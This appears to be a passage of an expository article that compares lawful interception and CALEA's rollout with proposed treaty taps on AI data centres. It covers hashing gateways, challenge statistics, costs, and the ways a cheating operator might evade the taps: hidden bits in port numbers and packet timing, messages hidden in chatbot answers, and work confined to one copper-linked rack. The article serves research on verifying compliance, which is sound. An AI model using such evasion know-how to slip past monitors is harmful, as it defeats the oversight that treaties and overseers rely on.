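# Lawful interception and carrier network monitoring as precedents for treaty taps in AI data centres

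## Lawful interception, backbone monitoring and treaty taps

Lawful interception is the copying of a particular person's communications by a telephone or internet company, under a legal order, for delivery to a government agency. Carriers in many countries have built equipment for it into their networks since the 1990s. Intelligence agencies also copy all the traffic on whole links of the internet's backbone, the long-distance cables that join networks, and then search the copy. More recently, AI governance researchers have proposed using the same kind of device to verify treaties. If states agree to limit how they develop or use powerful AI, taps on the networks of AI data centres might let one state check that another is complying. No treaty requires such taps yet, and the proposals have not been implemented. The closest practical experience comes from the carriers and agencies that have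 run the older kinds of taps for decades.

### What a tap copies

A network tap sits on the link between two machines. It passes traffic through in both directions and sends a copy to a separate port, where someone can record or inspect it. On a fibre-optic cable, the simplest tap is an optical splitter, which diverts a share of the light into a second fibre. It needs no power, so an electrical fault cannot bring the link down, and it has no network address, so ordinary network software cannot find it. The other common method, port mirroring, needs no new part on the line, because many switches and routers can copy the packets (the small units into which networks divide data) that pass through them. Mirroring is cheap, but an overloaded switch drops some of the copies. A splitter avoids this problem, although the machine receiving its output still has to keep up.

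The law usually treats the content and metadata collected by a tap separately. Content is what a message means, and metadata is the information around it: who sent it, to whom, when, from where and by what route. The British government's *Interception of communications code of practice* (2025) classes an email's subject line and body as content. It classes email addresses and IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) as metadata because the network needs them to function, even when they reveal some of the meaning.

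Metadata can be sensitive too. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights observed that content may be encrypted, or may reveal nothing of note, while the metadata can disclose the identity and location of both parties. Metadata collected in bulk can map a person's contacts, movements and browsing.

Targeted and bulk interception also differ in when the target is selected. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, split wiretapping into capture, filtering and delivery when it explained why it would not build wiretapping features into those standards (IETF, 2000). In targeted interception, the target is specified before any copying starts, and the carrier's equipment picks out that target's traffic. In bulk interception, an agency copies everything on a bearer, one communication channel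 carried on an optical fibre, and filters it afterwards. The agency can still search for individuals by running an email address or similar search term over the intercepted traffic, as the European Court of Human Rights explained, but it can find only what crossed the bearers it chose.

Under the code of practice, a British targeted warrant can cover a whole company, or every person who visits a particular terrorist website, without naming anyone. It counts as targeted because it describes in advance whom it covers.

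### Three practices

Interception by carriers is the most standardized of the three. The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994) requires American carriers to be able to isolate one subscriber's communications and deliver them, with the metadata, to the government. In Europe the requirement dates back to a Council resolution of January 1995, according to *Lawful Interception*, a page of the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). Governments, police agencies, network operators and equipment makers write ETSI's interception standards together, and countries around the world use them. The process is much the same everywhere. *Lawful Interception in mobile networks* (Rizzo, 2022) describes how the carrier receives a warrant, equipment at a capture point picks out the target's traffic, and a mediation function converts the copy into the format that the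 agency receives.

Backbone monitoring covers several activities that use similar equipment for different purposes. The best-known is bulk interception by intelligence agencies. In Britain, police forces and the tax authority can apply for targeted warrants, but only the heads of the three intelligence services can apply for a bulk warrant, whose main purpose must be to intercept communications that people outside the British Islands send or receive. The European Court accepted that states may run bulk interception systems to find threats to national security, but held unanimously that the British system, under the law then in force, violated the right to private life (*UK surveillance regime*, 2021). Researchers also tap backbone links to measure how internet traffic behaves, and do not target anyone. Operators tap their own networks to diagnose faults and catch intruders. A researcher's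 splitter may be physically identical to an agency's, but different people receive the copy, under different rules about what they may do with it.

Treaty taps are the newest idea. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists network taps as one of six ways to check compliance, which also include whistleblower programmes and power meters. It outlines a scheme in which devices that both sides have inspected would log a random sample of the data passing between machines. The verifier, the state or body checking compliance, would then look for discrepancies with what the data centre's operator had declared. Most of this data is east-west traffic, which moves between machines inside a data centre. A training run produces a great deal of it because thousands of chips have to share intermediate results.

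North-south traffic, by contrast, passes between the data centre and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every such link and giving the verifier only hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data; it changes if the data change, but does not reveal them. The operator keeps the full record, and the verifier can later pick a hash and demand the data behind it, for examination in a closed facility. An operator that has altered or deleted its record cannot produce data that match. The taps are meant to stop results from leaving the building unrecorded, but the paper acknowledges that they do not prevent a secret computation inside it.

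The table compares the practices. The first two columns follow American and British rules, and the third follows the two AI proposals. The backbone monitoring entries describe what intelligence agencies do.

| | Lawful interception by carriers | Bulk interception by agencies | Treaty taps (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the tap | A court or a minister, in an order that describes the target | A minister, when an intelligence agency applies | The parties to an agreement |
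| Who installs it | The carrier, in its own network | The agency, often with a carrier's help | Open; the verifier and the operator would each check the devices |
| Who is watched | A subscriber, or a group that the order describes | At first, everyone whose traffic crosses the chosen bearers | The operator of the data centre |
| Who must not know | The target, and carrier staff without authorization | The people whose traffic the agency copies | Nobody, as far as the tap goes; the verifier must not learn the operator's models, code or data |
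| What is kept | The target's metadata, content or both, at the agency | Whatever survives filtering and search | Hashes at the verifier and full data at the operator, or random samples in sealed devices |
| What counts as failure | The target notices, traffic goes missing, or the agency receives somebody else's | A threat crosses an untapped bearer or matches no search term | An undeclared computation escapes notice, or the verifier obtains secrets |

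### A third party and a checked party

When police listen to a suspect's calls, the carrier that owns the network is a third party. Interception costs the carrier money and may damage its customers' goodwill, but it usually has no stake in what the suspect is hiding. An AI operator under a treaty is itself the party being checked, so it has a direct stake in what the tap reveals. It also knows about the tap, and will probably have taken a sample device apart to see what is inside.

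A treaty tap on a data centre that runs a chatbot would not be wiretapping as the IETF defines it. Under that definition, a third party deliberately targets traffic and receives it against the sender's normal expectation, without the sender or any recipient knowing. A person who sends the chatbot a question may not know about the tap, but the operator, which receives the question, does. The operator also knows about the tap when it sends the answer, so the arrangement is closer to a company opening its books to an auditor.

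That comparison works less well where the owner of a data centre rents its machines to other firms. The tenant might then be breaking the rules, and the owner would be in a position similar to the carrier's. The AI proposals mostly treat the operator as a single party, so this case deserves more attention.

Much of the engineering in lawful interception exists to keep the target from noticing it. In *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks*, Baker, Foster and Sharp (2004) assumed that the target could trace the route of packets and spot small interruptions in service, so they placed the capture point on the traffic's normal path. A treaty tap doesn't need to be hidden. It can be visible and add a small delay, and the operator can be required to format its traffic conveniently for the tap.

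With treaty taps, the problem is mutual trust rather than concealment. A verifier cannot rely on the data centre operator to run the equipment honestly, the way an agency mostly relies on a carrier, and the operator has good reason to fear that the tap is a spying device. Cankaya and colleagues also use optical splitters to address that fear. The operator gets its own copy of everything sent to the verifier and can confirm that it contains only hashes.

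Operating a tap openly can make it less effective. The IETF judged that wiretapping works well when the target is unaware of it or believes himself innocent, but is much less useful against an alerted and technically competent adversary. A cheating AI operator would be such an adversary, and would also control the building. However, the evasions the IETF had in mind, such as going to an internet café, depend on the target being free to use another connection. A treaty could remove that freedom by having inspectors check the building for undeclared cables, though they might not find every one. A missed link would matter more than in police work, because police who miss one of a suspect's calls still have the rest, while a verifier is trying to show that something is not happening, and a single unknown link can be enough to undermine that conclusion.

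### Why compare them at all

Given these differences, nuclear arms control is probably the better political precedent, since there too rival states inspect each other and the host's own people accompany the inspectors. But carriers, unlike arms inspectors, have had to copy traffic continuously from a working commercial network. For decades governments have compelled access to networks they do not own, and have had to settle who pays for it, which staff may know about it, what format the data take and what happens when the equipment fails.

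The literature on AI verification has little of this to draw on. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements through control of hardware, assesses only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies they describe still need building or stress-testing, and Cankaya and colleagues have yet to test their complete device. Baker and colleagues also fear that a tap could hide functions for espionage or sabotage. The IETF raised a similar worry a quarter of a century earlier, when it argued that a wiretapping function makes a system less secure even while nobody is using it.

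Four questions largely decide how far the older experience carries over:

- **Capture points.** Where in the network can a tap see the traffic that matters, and what never passes that place? Carriers can often tap near the customer's own connection. An AI data centre offers a choice between its outer links and the far busier ones inside.
- **Operator cooperation.** What makes the owner of a network help, and what does it do when it would rather not? A carrier answers to the law of the country where it operates. An AI operator may have its own government on its side.
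- **Data volumes.** How much can anyone copy, store and search? For a tap on the links between servers, at roughly 100 gigabytes per second, Baker and colleagues estimate that a one-terabyte drive would fill in about ten seconds.
- **Circumvention.** How do people get around a tap, by encryption, by another route or by hiding one message inside another, and how much harder does it become to stop them when they know exactly where the tap is?

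## How the proposed taps on AI data centres would work

An AI operator will not give a rival state a copy of its traffic, which contains customers' conversations and sometimes the models themselves. But the verifier has no reason to trust a record that the operator could have edited. The proposals therefore leave the data with the operator and give the verifier only hashes.

### Declaring, hashing and challenging

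Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, a research note from April 2026, sets out the basic procedure. With a few details from related papers, it runs as follows:

1. The operator declares what its chips are doing, including which models, code and data it is using.
2. Taps on the network timestamp and hash the traffic. They sign each hash, which proves which device produced it, and send it to the verifier.
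3. The operator stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
4. The verifier picks some of the hashes and challenges the operator to produce the data behind them.
5. The operator puts those data into a secure cluster of computers, with whatever the cluster needs to repeat the computation. The cluster reruns it, hashes the result and compares the hashes. Only a verdict comes out.

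In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, a chatbot sends each token (a word or a piece of one) in its own packet, and the tap computes one hash for every 150 packets. One answer takes 120 packets and the next takes 70, so the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 packets of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the operator looks it up in an index and submits both prompts and both answers. The cluster then has to reproduce the same 150 packets exactly, or the hashes will not match.

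The parties can choose how much traffic goes into one hash. Hashing every packet separately would let the verifier check very small pieces of work, but would produce a very large number of hashes. A single hash for a whole month would take almost no space, but the cluster would need to redo a month of computation to check it.

Hashes of very short pieces of text also leak information. A hash conceals data only if nobody can guess the data, and a language model has a vocabulary of roughly 200,000 tokens. A verifier that received one hash per token could hash the entire vocabulary and use the resulting table to look up the chatbot's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculated that one specialised chip, running for a month at the speed of Bitcoin-mining hardware, could recover plausible passages of up to about seven tokens. This is easy to prevent if the operator sends ten tokens at a time or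 the tap hashes a hundred packets together.

A matching hash shows that the declared computation explains that piece of traffic, but not that the chips did nothing else. To show that, the verifier has to argue that the declared work would have kept the chips busy nearly all the time, leaving little capacity for a secret job.

The secure cluster is the one place where the verifier's machines analyse the operator's secrets in depth, so both sides have to guard it. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the operator supervises their use and limits what leaves the room. *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account of the design, puts the cluster inside the data centre and gives each side its own computer there. Both computers rerun the work. The verifier's can also run any other analysis, such as checking an answer for bomb-making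 instructions, because it can send out only a signed verdict. If a check fails, a neutral third party's computer might analyse the same data, or the treaty might require human inspectors to visit.

This arrangement lets the taps stay very simple, which is one reason *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. A tap only has to hash and timestamp traffic at high speed. A small circuit can do this, and experts from both sides have some hope of inspecting it. Deciding whether a computation broke the rules may take complicated software, but that software can run later, on other machines and on a small sample.

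### The gateway at the edge of the building

In a June 2026 paper, Cankaya and colleagues turn the procedure into a design for a device they call a Secure Gateway Device. It handles north-south traffic, and a large site would probably use many of them, perhaps one for each group of a few thousand chips.

Customers' requests reach the building encrypted. The operator's equipment decrypts them, and they pass through the gateway as readable text before going to individual servers. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the gateway hashes the encrypted version, and the operator must keep the keys so that it can later decrypt its records for a challenge. Cankaya expects this to be manageable on most current systems. The exception is chips with security hardware that hides the keys even from the data centre's owner.

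Unlike an ordinary tap, the gateway also changes the traffic. Every packet has a header with delivery information, and a cheating operator could hide messages in header fields that can take almost any value. One is the port number, which identifies a particular connection on a machine. A client that chooses port 5000 to mean zero and port 5001 to mean one can pass a hidden bit with every connection. At 1,000 requests per second, this adds up to about ten megabytes a day. When the data centre opens the connection itself, it can choose from about 28,000 ports, enough to encode nearly 15 bits each time. The gateway overwrites these fields and keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right place.

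The replacement values have to be random, because attackers who can predict them can hijack connections. But whoever chose the values could hide messages in them, so the design uses a coin-flip protocol. The operator's machine and the verifier's machine each commit to a number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two so that neither side can control the result. The machines prepare these numbers in bulk so that packets don't have to wait for them.

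Longer and shorter gaps between packets can also encode messages, so the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. Users would hardly notice the delay, because a chatbot already takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token.

Finally, the gateway hashes only the payload (the packet without its header). Operators rarely store headers, so a hash that included them could not be reproduced later unless operators started storing them. None of this cleaning affects messages hidden in the wording of the chatbot's answers, the largest leak remaining in the design.

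The verifier trusts the processor that computes the hashes, but the operator doesn't, and the processor handles the operator's data in readable form. The operator can tolerate this because the processor can communicate with the verifier only through a single optical fibre. The operator's splitter on that fibre copies the hashes, and the operator checks them against hashes it computes from the original data. The operator also controls a re-timing device on the fibre, which stops the processor from signalling through the timing of the hashes. Because that device could tamper with the hashes, another splitter after it returns a copy to the verifier's processor for comparison.

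Each side can use its own electronics and check the other's from outside. The shared parts are pieces of glass with no circuits in them. The alternative would be a chip that both sides trust, and Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to verify chip manufacturing which found that no single technique would be enough against a highly capable adversary. I think the more fragile assumption is that the gateway is the only way for data to leave the building, which its designers leave to others to ensure.

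### How many challenges are enough

The verifier can't check everything, but it doesn't need to. If a fraction p of the operator's records is false and the verifier challenges k records at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 challenges have a 96% probability of detecting misreporting of 0.1% of records. The formula doesn't include the amount of traffic, so a data centre ten times larger needs no more challenges. *If you can't trust then verify* gives a rule of thumb for the same calculation. If n random checks find no failures, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 3/n of the traffic is false. That limit is 1% after 300 clean checks and 0.03% after 10,000.

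These small percentages can still represent a lot of text. Cankaya assumes that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) produces about 100 million tokens per second, so 0.1% of its output is 100,000 tokens, or roughly a novel, every second. Rare violations are also hard to find by challenging records. If one record in a million is false, 3,200 challenges have only a 0.3% chance of hitting one. Repeated checks help if the cheating continues. If an operator falsifies 0.01% of its records, 3,200 challenges have a 27% chance of finding a false one, and repeating them daily for ten days raises that chance to 96%.

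The formula assumes that the taps capture all the traffic, that the operator can't predict the verifier's choices, and that a false record always fails its check. The last assumption is the hardest to satisfy. AI chips round numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which they add them up, so an honest rerun may produce a slightly different answer. If the cluster rejects these small differences, honest operators will fail, but a cheater can hide information in any differences it accepts. Cankaya and colleagues point to recent work showing that a model's answers are exactly repeatable when the hardware, the software and the number of requests processed together stay the same. The operator would have to log all three.

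Training is harder to check than answering customers' requests because it has no neat pairs of prompts and answers, and the machines constantly exchange results. *If you can't trust then verify* notes that a typical audit might require the whole data centre to stop and rerun its work from the last saved copy of the model.

### Traffic and cost at the edge

North-south taps look cheap because chatbots send out very little data for the amount of computation they do. Cankaya's estimate starts with a commercial unit of 32 servers and 256 GPUs. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has reported that each of its servers that generates answers produces about 14,800 tokens per second. At DeepSeek's ratio of servers processing prompts to servers generating answers, 26 of the 32 would generate answers, for a total of about 385,000 tokens per second. In OpenAI's streaming format, a message containing the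 single token "Hello" is 228 characters long, nearly all of it overhead. Cankaya rounds this up to 250 bytes per token, which gives 96 megabytes per second, or about 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s). An ordinary network card can handle more than ten times as much.

A data centre with 200,000 GPUs contains just under 800 such units, so its total is about 600 Gb/s. This figure covers only chatbot traffic at full use, and Cankaya warns that other traffic at the edge may be larger. The cost estimate therefore allows for 100 times as much, or 60 Tb/s. That would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers (the parts that convert between light and electrical signals) at $450 each, or $885,000 in total. This is about 0.01% of the cost of Colossus 1, a data centre of about the same size that the AI company xAI built for around $9.3 billion.

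These estimates come from published specifications, and nobody involved had measurements of the traffic at the edge of a real AI data centre. The margin of 100 still makes the conclusion fairly robust. Even if the parts cost ten times more than Cankaya expects, they would come to only 0.1% of the facility's cost. But the estimate leaves out guards, cameras and inspections, which could easily cost more than the taps.

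### Taps inside the data centre

The links that carry east-west traffic between the same 256-GPU unit and other units may have a combined capacity of 204.8 terabits per second, more than 250,000 times the unit's estimated traffic with the outside world. Nobody could store that much data. Tapping only some of the links wouldn't work either, because the operator could move a secret job to the others.

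Cankaya proposes putting a splitter on every link but recording only one link at a time. The splitters feed an optical switch, which picks a link at random and connects it to the recording equipment. Recording 0.01% of the traffic would mean handling about 20 Gb/s. The operator can't predict which moments will be recorded. Even a brief sample might contain gradients, the adjustments that machines exchange during training, which are detailed enough to effectively identify the computation that produced them. The operator would label each transfer with the job, model layer and training step to help the verifier find the matching step.

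Hashes are less useful for east-west traffic because the operator can't store all of it to answer later challenges, and if it regenerates the data with even a tiny difference, the hash won't match. The taps may therefore have to store the sampled data itself, which would make them a more attractive target for spies than a gateway that sends out only hashes.

Cankaya estimates that the equipment for tapping links between units would cost about $25,000 per unit, or 0.2% of the unit's $12 million price. Tapping deeper into the network raises the cost to as much as 1.5%, partly because the operator may have to replace transceivers. Taps on the links to storage, which would show what models and data the chips load, would cost between 0.3% and 0.75%, depending on which of the note's two estimates one uses.

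The splitters also divert light from the working link. The type of fibre that usually joins units can lose 5% or 10% of its light and still work, but a cheaper type common inside units can lose 5% at most, and only with direct cabling. Cankaya cites Meta's published measurements of its own optical equipment and expects that diverting even 10% would noticeably increase failures across a large fleet. A momentary fault on one link can interrupt a training run on thousands of chips.

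The supply of optical switches is another constraint, since each unit needs one. Covering the about 15 million high-end chips that Cankaya assumes exist worldwide would require about 58,600 switches, and manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023. Cankaya suggests starting with taps at the edge, adding storage taps within about a year, and extending coverage to the links between chips over several years.

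Copper links are the hardest to tap. Chips inside a rack usually communicate through copper wires over distances of a few metres, and no passive part can split off a usable copy of such a fast electrical signal, so a tap has to receive the signal, clean it up and send it on. One option is to alter the switch chips inside the rack so that they copy some of the traffic to a separate output, which only the manufacturer can do. The other is to insert a signal repeater with an extra output, which also needs a manufacturer's help and adds about 60 billionths of a second at each step, a significant delay on these links. Cankaya expects either approach to take at least a year before production could begin.

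Racks are getting bigger. Nvidia's current design joins 72 GPUs with copper, and a planned one would join 576. Cankaya judges that one of the larger racks could train a model that counted as frontier in April 2026. If so, an operator could do a lot of forbidden work inside a single rack, without sending any data past the optical taps on the links between racks. The verifier would then have to rely on the taps at the edge and on storage.

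### Sampling, perimeters and speed limits

Baker and colleagues' earlier proposal focuses on these internal links. They would mostly sample at the server level, because they consider taps on individual chips very difficult. The logs would include the low-level instructions that the chips receive. How to tell from these logs whether a cluster ran only the declared program is, in their words, "an unsolved problem". The gateway design avoids much of this difficulty by comparing prompts with answers, but it reveals less about what happens in between.

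*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) takes an approach closer to the gateway. It proposes "digital perimeters" that, as Cankaya and colleagues describe them, commit to a cluster's traffic.

A much simpler option is to limit how fast groups of chips can communicate, without looking at what they send. This could block large training runs because answering customers' requests needs far less communication between servers than training does. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on two servers with two GPUs each in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026). Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, compared with about 10 kilobytes per second for a chatbot. Image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes per second, which was still under their proposed limit of one megabyte per second. They also tried DiLoCo, a training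 method in which the servers exchange results only occasionally. It cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts still set off the alarm.

Speed limits reveal almost nothing about the operator's business, and software to monitor them takes only a few weeks of work to install. But this prototype ran on the operator's own machines, so the operator could easily falsify the readings. Loading a model also breaks the limit, so the rules need an exception for it. Some newer kinds of training communicate much less than the kind Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested. If a treaty banned only large conventional training runs, a secure version of this monitoring might be enough. It would not show which model the chips were running or what the model was being used for, so the verifier would need the content to enforce rules about those things.

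### What has been built

Many of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange uses dozens of programmable taps to timestamp trading traffic, where some traders try to hide their activity. Researchers have built devices that clean headers at 100 Gb/s. But each of these devices serves a single owner who trusts it, while a treaty tap has to satisfy two parties who expect each other to cheat.

Cankaya and colleagues have run their gateway only as a software simulation, at about 39 megabits per second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a single 100 Gb/s link. Physical prototypes of network taps do exist. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit one to Ulyssean in 2025 and another to Amodo in 2026. A working prototype shows that the parts fit together, but it is much weaker evidence on the more doubtful question of whether the system would survive an attack by a state that owns the building.

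The field is also small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on what a first version should include and began planning small demonstrations. They were short of engineers and money. Cankaya and colleagues think one AI server, one gateway and one verification server could make a useful demonstration, since a full-sized system would mostly add more of the same hardware. At that scale, they expect the main technical difficulty to shift to physical security and to testing by specialists who try to break in.

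## How CALEA put capture points into American networks

American police had few technical problems tapping plain telephone lines, but mobile phones and features such as call forwarding made wiretaps harder. Writing for a federal appeal court in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, Tatel (2000) traced CALEA to 183 cases that the FBI had described to Congress, in which technical obstacles kept agencies from fully carrying out authorized surveillance. Most of these obstacles came from the new calling features and from mobile networks that could handle only a few wiretaps at once. CALEA, which Congress passed in October 1994, required carriers to make sure that police could still use their existing wiretap powers on new equipment, but gave police no new powers to listen.

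### What the law required

Section 103 of the Act, now part of the U.S. Code, lists four things that a carrier's equipment must be able to do when a court order or other lawful authorization arrives:

1. Isolate one subscriber's communications, without anyone else's, so that the government can intercept them as they happen.
2. Isolate the metadata showing where each communication came from and went, if the carrier can reasonably get at them, in a form that the agency can match to the communication.
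3. Deliver both in a format that the government can send over its own lines to a place away from the carrier's premises.
4. Do this unobtrusively and with little disturbance to service, while protecting other people's communications and the secrecy of the interception.

A carrier's employee has to activate each interception. The Act does not cover encryption that the carrier cannot undo, or information services such as email.

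The Act specifies what carriers must be able to do and leaves the engineering to them. Law enforcement agencies may not dictate a design or veto a new feature. Industry bodies write the technical standards, and a carrier that follows a published standard counts as compliant (a safe harbour). Anyone who considers a standard deficient can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, to set a better one. If no standard exists, carriers must still comply and work out for themselves how to do so.

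Who paid to modify equipment depended largely on when it was installed. The government could agree to pay the reasonable cost of modifying equipment in place by 1 January 1995. If it did not agree to a carrier's request for payment, that equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced it or significantly upgraded it. Carriers generally had to cover the cost of compliance for newer equipment themselves. Congress authorized $500 million for the government's share. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004), an audit of the programme, describes that sum as a compromise between guesses. The industry had predicted costs of $3 billion to $5 billion and the FBI $500 million to $1 billion, but few of the estimates on either side were supported by formal engineering analysis.

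Carriers had four years to comply, until 25 October 1998. The FCC could grant extensions of up to two years if the technology was not available in time. A court could fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day. However, it could issue an enforcement order only if the police had no reasonable alternative and the carrier could reasonably have complied.

### Four years of argument over nine features

The FBI published its requirements in June 1996, and the industry published its standard, J-STD-025, in December 1997, ten months before the deadline. One carrier said interception software usually takes 18 to 24 months to develop, according to *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), a follow-up audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. In September 1998 the FCC moved the deadline for newer equipment to June 2000, because carriers could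 not yet buy anything that met the standard.

By then the standard was in dispute. In March 1998 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the FCC to remove two features, one of which gave police the location of the antenna nearest a mobile phone. A day later the Justice Department and the FBI asked for nine more features, soon known as the "punch list". The FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999) kept everything in J-STD-025 and added six of the nine features.

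The table shows what happened to each request. The costs, taken from the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, are the revenues that five equipment makers expected from supplying each feature. The same companies expected $916 million from the basic standard.

| Feature the Justice Department wanted | Estimated cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content of conference calls that the target sets up | $37 million | Granted in 1999 |
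| Notice of who joins, leaves or is on hold in a conference call | $64 million | Granted in 1999, set aside in 2000, restored in 2002 |
| The target's use of features such as call forwarding | $35 million | Granted in 1999, set aside in 2000, restored in 2002 |
| Signals sent to the target's phone, such as busy tones | $57 million | Granted in 1999, set aside in 2000, restored in 2002 |
| Timing data for matching metadata to content | $20 million | Granted in 1999 |
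| Digits dialled after a call connects | $121 million | Granted in 1999, set aside in 2000, restored in 2002 |
| A message confirming that the interception still works | $37 million | Refused |
| A tone that reveals a failure of the delivery line | $3 million | Refused |
| Notice that the target has changed his calling features | $40 million | Refused |

Industry associations and privacy groups challenged four of the six features in court and won in August 2000. Judge Tatel found that the FCC had never explained why these features counted as information about a call's origin or destination. J-STD-025 defined those terms as telephone numbers, but the FCC had extended them to cover a call-waiting tone and even a caller on hold, whom it described as a "temporary origin". Congress had given the industry "the first crack" at writing the standard, so the FCC had to identify a deficiency in the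 standard before overriding it.

The court also objected to how the FCC had handled cost and privacy. The FCC had judged the expense "not so exorbitant" as to rule the features out, but its lawyer could not say how much would have been too much. Tatel put the increase over the basic standard at more than 45%, but that figure covers all nine requests, including the three the FCC had refused. The four in dispute came to $277 million, or about 30%.

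The privacy problem concerned the digits dialled after a call connects. Some are telephone numbers, as when a caller reaches a long-distance company and then dials a friend. Others are bank account numbers, passwords or prescription numbers. Police could get dialled numbers by certifying that they were relevant to an investigation, but they needed a warrant to listen to a call. The FCC knew that carriers could not separate the two kinds of digits and had ordered them to hand over both.

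The FCC's *Order on Remand* (2002) adopted a wider definition of call information and restored all four features. It gave carriers until 30 June 2002 to provide them, less than three months after its release. On cost, the FCC pointed out that the FBI had agreed to buy the software for more than 90% of switches, the computers that connect calls, and that most carriers could install it during routine upgrades. Five manufacturers had already put all six features into a single software package, so removing one might not have saved money.

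The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General blamed this dispute more than anything else for the slow rollout on wireline (fixed-line) networks. The extra features do not seem to have been worth the delay. Qwest, a large carrier, estimated that the original standard already provided about 95% of what the law required. Four wireline carriers told the auditors what share of the wiretap orders they received between 2002 and 2004 needed the extra features, and the figures ranged from under 1% to 6.25%. Some agencies avoided the features because of high fees or because the carrier could not supply them, so demand might have been greater on a working system. But police went without most of the basic standard's benefits on wireline networks while the dispute over the extra features continued.

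### From a software licence to a working tap

The FBI decided to pay the manufacturers first. Between 1998 and 2003 it bought licences from them that let any carrier using their switches have the interception software free. Buying in bulk cut the price from the $734 million the manufacturers first requested to about $450 million. But the manufacturers refused to reveal their costs, so the auditors could not judge whether the lower price was reasonable.

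Before a licensed switch can serve as a capture point, the carrier must load the software, activate it, write procedures for its staff and sometimes install extra hardware. By 2004 the FBI had spent most of the fund on licences and had paid only one carrier to activate the software, Qwest in Salt Lake City, before the 2002 Winter Olympics. According to FBI data in the 2004 audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the software was loaded on 6,127 of 14,677 wireline switches (42%). The FBI believed that carriers had activated it on far fewer.

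Negotiations over activation went slowly. In September 2005 the FBI agreed to pay two carriers $4.5 million for 1,825 switches, roughly $2,500 each. Staff turnover at a third carrier delayed its talks. A fourth initially asked for $170 million, far more than remained in the fund, and the FBI broke off discussions.

### What the auditors could count

The FBI estimated in the March 2006 audit that, after more than ten years and more than $450 million in spending, only 10% to 20% of wireline switches had active interception software. It estimated that about 50% of pre-1995 mobile switches and 90% of newer ones had it.

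These numbers are weak, partly because the FBI had given the same percentages two years earlier. The 2004 audit's summary also gives the wireline figure as a share of all wireline equipment, while its main text gives it as a share of only the switches with software already loaded. If the main text is correct, between 4% and 8% of all wireline switches would have had a working tap.

The auditors also asked five wireline carriers directly. The carriers reported that all 1,285 of their newer switches complied, as did 1,624 of their 4,135 older ones (39%). Those 2,909 compliant switches alone equal about 20% of the national total from 2004, so if the carriers' reports were accurate, the FBI's estimate was probably too low.

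The difference between old and new equipment is weaker evidence for building taps in from the start than it looks, because the cut-off date also determined who paid. Carriers with gaps in their older equipment told the auditors that they were waiting for reimbursement. They had little reason not to wait, because old equipment counted as compliant until the government agreed to pay. These data therefore cannot separate the effect of a switch's age from the effect of who paid.

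The differences among carriers suggest that money mattered a good deal. One carrier had activated the software on none of its 1,900 older switches, another on one of 290, a third on 989 of 1,311, and a fourth on all 634, so old switches could evidently run it. The fourth carrier had 747 switches in total, as did a carrier that reported spending nearly $24,000 per switch, almost ten times what the FBI later agreed to pay elsewhere. The two are probably the same company. The auditors did not verify the carriers' costs and warned against comparing them, but retrofitting may have been expensive for some networks.

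New equipment did not guarantee a working tap either. In the FBI's 2004 data, only 51% of newer wireline switches had the software loaded. The five carriers may have been better prepared than the rest of the industry or caught up by the time the auditors interviewed them.

A more basic problem was that nobody had a list of carriers. States license them, and the FCC told the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General that it did not know how many existed. CALEA also did not require carriers to prove that they complied, so the FBI tried to infer compliance from requests for more time. About 1,400 carriers had asked for an extension in 2000 and only 400 did so in 2004, so the FBI concluded that the other 1,000 must have complied. The auditors could not confirm this conclusion, partly because the 400 were not necessarily among the original 1,400. FCC officials could not tell which carriers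 had installed the software and which had not, in the hope of never receiving a wiretap order.

As of 2006, the government had never brought an enforcement action under CALEA. The FBI said that the extensions and the payment rule left it with nobody to sue. An industry representative took the lack of lawsuits as evidence that no carrier's failure had deprived the police of anything important. Local police said that they didn't bother to get an order when they knew a carrier could not carry out the interception, which meant that these failures left no record.

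Where carriers had activated the software, they could start an interception from a central office, often within a day. Previously, staff from the carrier and the agency had to be at the switch, and data could take weeks to arrive. But much of the retrofitting went into wireline networks, which mattered less every year. In 2004, 88% of the wiretaps that courts authorized were for portable devices. The FBI gave the auditors 23 examples of failed interceptions, none of them on wireline networks. Sixteen involved push-to-talk, a walkie-talkie service that some mobile carriers had launched without any means of interception. The auditors advised the FBI to reconsider spending its last $45 million on wireline switches.

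### Broadband and a fixed deadline

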